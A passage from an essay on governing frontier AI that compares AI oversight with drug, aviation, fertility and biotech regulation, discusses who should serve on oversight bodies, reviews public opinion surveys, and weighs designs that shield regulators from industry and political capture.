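| Slow change | Reactors that run for decades | A new model may replace the last within months | Continuous checks instead of one approval |
| A bounded product | A drug for a named disease | One model can write code, give medical advice and help an attacker | Checks on the company, plus separate rules for risky uses |

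The lack of agreed standards is the most serious difference. It leaves the decision about acceptable risk to a public body, but that body does not have to wait for complete agreement. Legislatures often set limits while experts still disagree, and change them later.

The speed of AI development mainly affects what form oversight should take. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor in November, so a ten-month review would have lasted longer than Astra was OpenAI's best model. Inspectors already working inside the company could keep up better. Rapid development also weakens the case for trusting developers, because a company's good record with last year's models is weaker evidence about this year's.

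The case for early checks is stronger for AI than for aviation because the FAA can ground an airliner after a crash, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves or the company itself have put them on the internet. For models that could do great damage in the wrong hands, a check after release may come too late.

The choice of industries is also biased. Enron, Tuskegee and Fukushima are famous because self-regulation or weak oversight failed there, while arrangements that work attract less attention. In 1974, before anyone had been hurt, leading biologists saw a possible danger in their own work and called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and no known public disaster followed.

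Asilomar was a success for professional judgement, but that judgement soon had outside backing, when the NIH made the precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. The biologists also had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared. The case supports letting developers propose rules early, with a public body able to enforce them.

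### Who should sit among the overseers?

Oversight needs technical experts, because nobody else can tell whether a company's tests are sound. In Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger argue that these experts should not do the job alone. Engineers long designed seat belts and crash tests around the average male body, and women died more often in comparable crashes. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate for patients with darker skin. Vallor and Luger overstate the first case by saying that women die at "vastly" higher rates. The US road safety agency put the difference at about 18% in older cars and 6% in those built since 2010. But the improvement suggests that the problem could be fixed once people looked for it.

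Ethicists can expose weak arguments and point out ethical choices that look purely technical. Their training doesn't entitle them to the final word, and a company or minister could pick ethicists who already agree with them. People affected by a system can report harms that neither developers nor ethicists expect. Elected bodies have the best claim to set limits for everyone, although they represent only their own voters. Indian developers had no vote in the United States, for example, but Constantin notes that they lost access to two Anthropic models overnight in June when the US government ordered the models suspended.

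Britain's fertility regulator combines these groups in a way that AI regulators could copy. Its chair and deputy chair may not be doctors or embryo researchers, and specialists must hold at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats. Parliament itself banned researchers from growing embryos beyond 14 days, a limit proposed by a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. When scientists later wanted to use a third person's DNA to prevent certain inherited diseases, experts reviewed the safety, the regulator consulted the public, and in 2015 Parliament voted to allow it.

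That process let people with deep moral disagreements accept a decision, or at least know whom to blame for it, but it took years. For AI, a legislature could set broad limits in advance and leave a mixed board to apply them to each model.

A single lay member may achieve little. Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed 32 lay or outside members of American research review boards in 2003. Most valued the work, but many said scientists on their boards had sometimes treated them disrespectfully. Several lay members, with their own adviser and some control over the agenda, would be harder to ignore.

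Citizens' panels bring in more people and give them time to learn. In 2006 a panel advising NICE, which decides what treatments the English health service should offer, considered whether the service should spend extra money to save someone in immediate danger. Most members said it sometimes should. NICE declined to adopt the rule because other patients would lose care. The panel had revealed a difference in values between the public and the professionals but had no power to settle it.

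In 2023, Anthropic tried something similar with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles but kept control over which principles its products would follow. Developers can use such exercises to learn what people want without being obliged to act on it.

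### What the public says it wants

Americans have about as little confidence in the overseers as in the developers. In the Pew survey published in 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the AI experts surveyed, the figures were 55% and 53%.

People can distrust the government and still want rules. In 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% favoured independent experts, far more than favoured the government or the companies.

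The wording probably raised support, because "independent experts" sounds attractive and respondents were not told that the company might choose and pay them. The question about speed mentioned a drawback of slower development but not its size, so some people might change their minds if the delay meant waiting years for a medicine. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026. They still suggest that people want to involve somebody other than the developer, and that handing everything to a government department would not satisfy them.

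### Protecting overseers from both industry and government

Protecting a regulator from capture by either companies or politicians can increase the risk of capture by the other. A regulator with strong powers is harder for companies to ignore but also more useful to a vindictive president. If nobody can dismiss its leaders, they are safe from political pressure but may become lazy or arrogant.

| Design | Protection from industry | Protection from government | What can still go wrong |
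|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the regulator apart from agencies that promote or buy AI | Some | Strong | The same president may appoint all their leaders |
| Fund it with a compulsory fee on companies | Strong | Some | Politicians can still cut its budget or abolish it |
| Reserve many seats for people outside AI and auditing | Strong | Little | Insiders may control the information |
| Let several governments appoint the board | Some | Strong | Members may deadlock or refuse to share secrets |
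| Require a court order to stop a model | None | Strong | The court may be too slow, or defer to the government |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the third and fourth designs for a body that would oversee AI auditors. International membership could make such a body harder to influence, because several governments are less likely to want the same favour from it. But the United States might not let foreign appointees see details of its most powerful models, so international membership may suit the body that writes standards better than the one that investigates companies.

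Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another protection against capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the power to take a company to court if the regulator would not. A company would then have to win over two overseers with different interests. The groups could be captured too, or could pursue their own causes at the public's expense, so they would need rivals able to replace them.

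AI would require tighter limits on access to information. Congress could add to the FRONTIER Act a small panel with security clearance, chosen by neither the company nor the Commerce Department. The panel would receive each verifier's report at the same time as the company and the department, and could object publicly if both preferred to stay silent.
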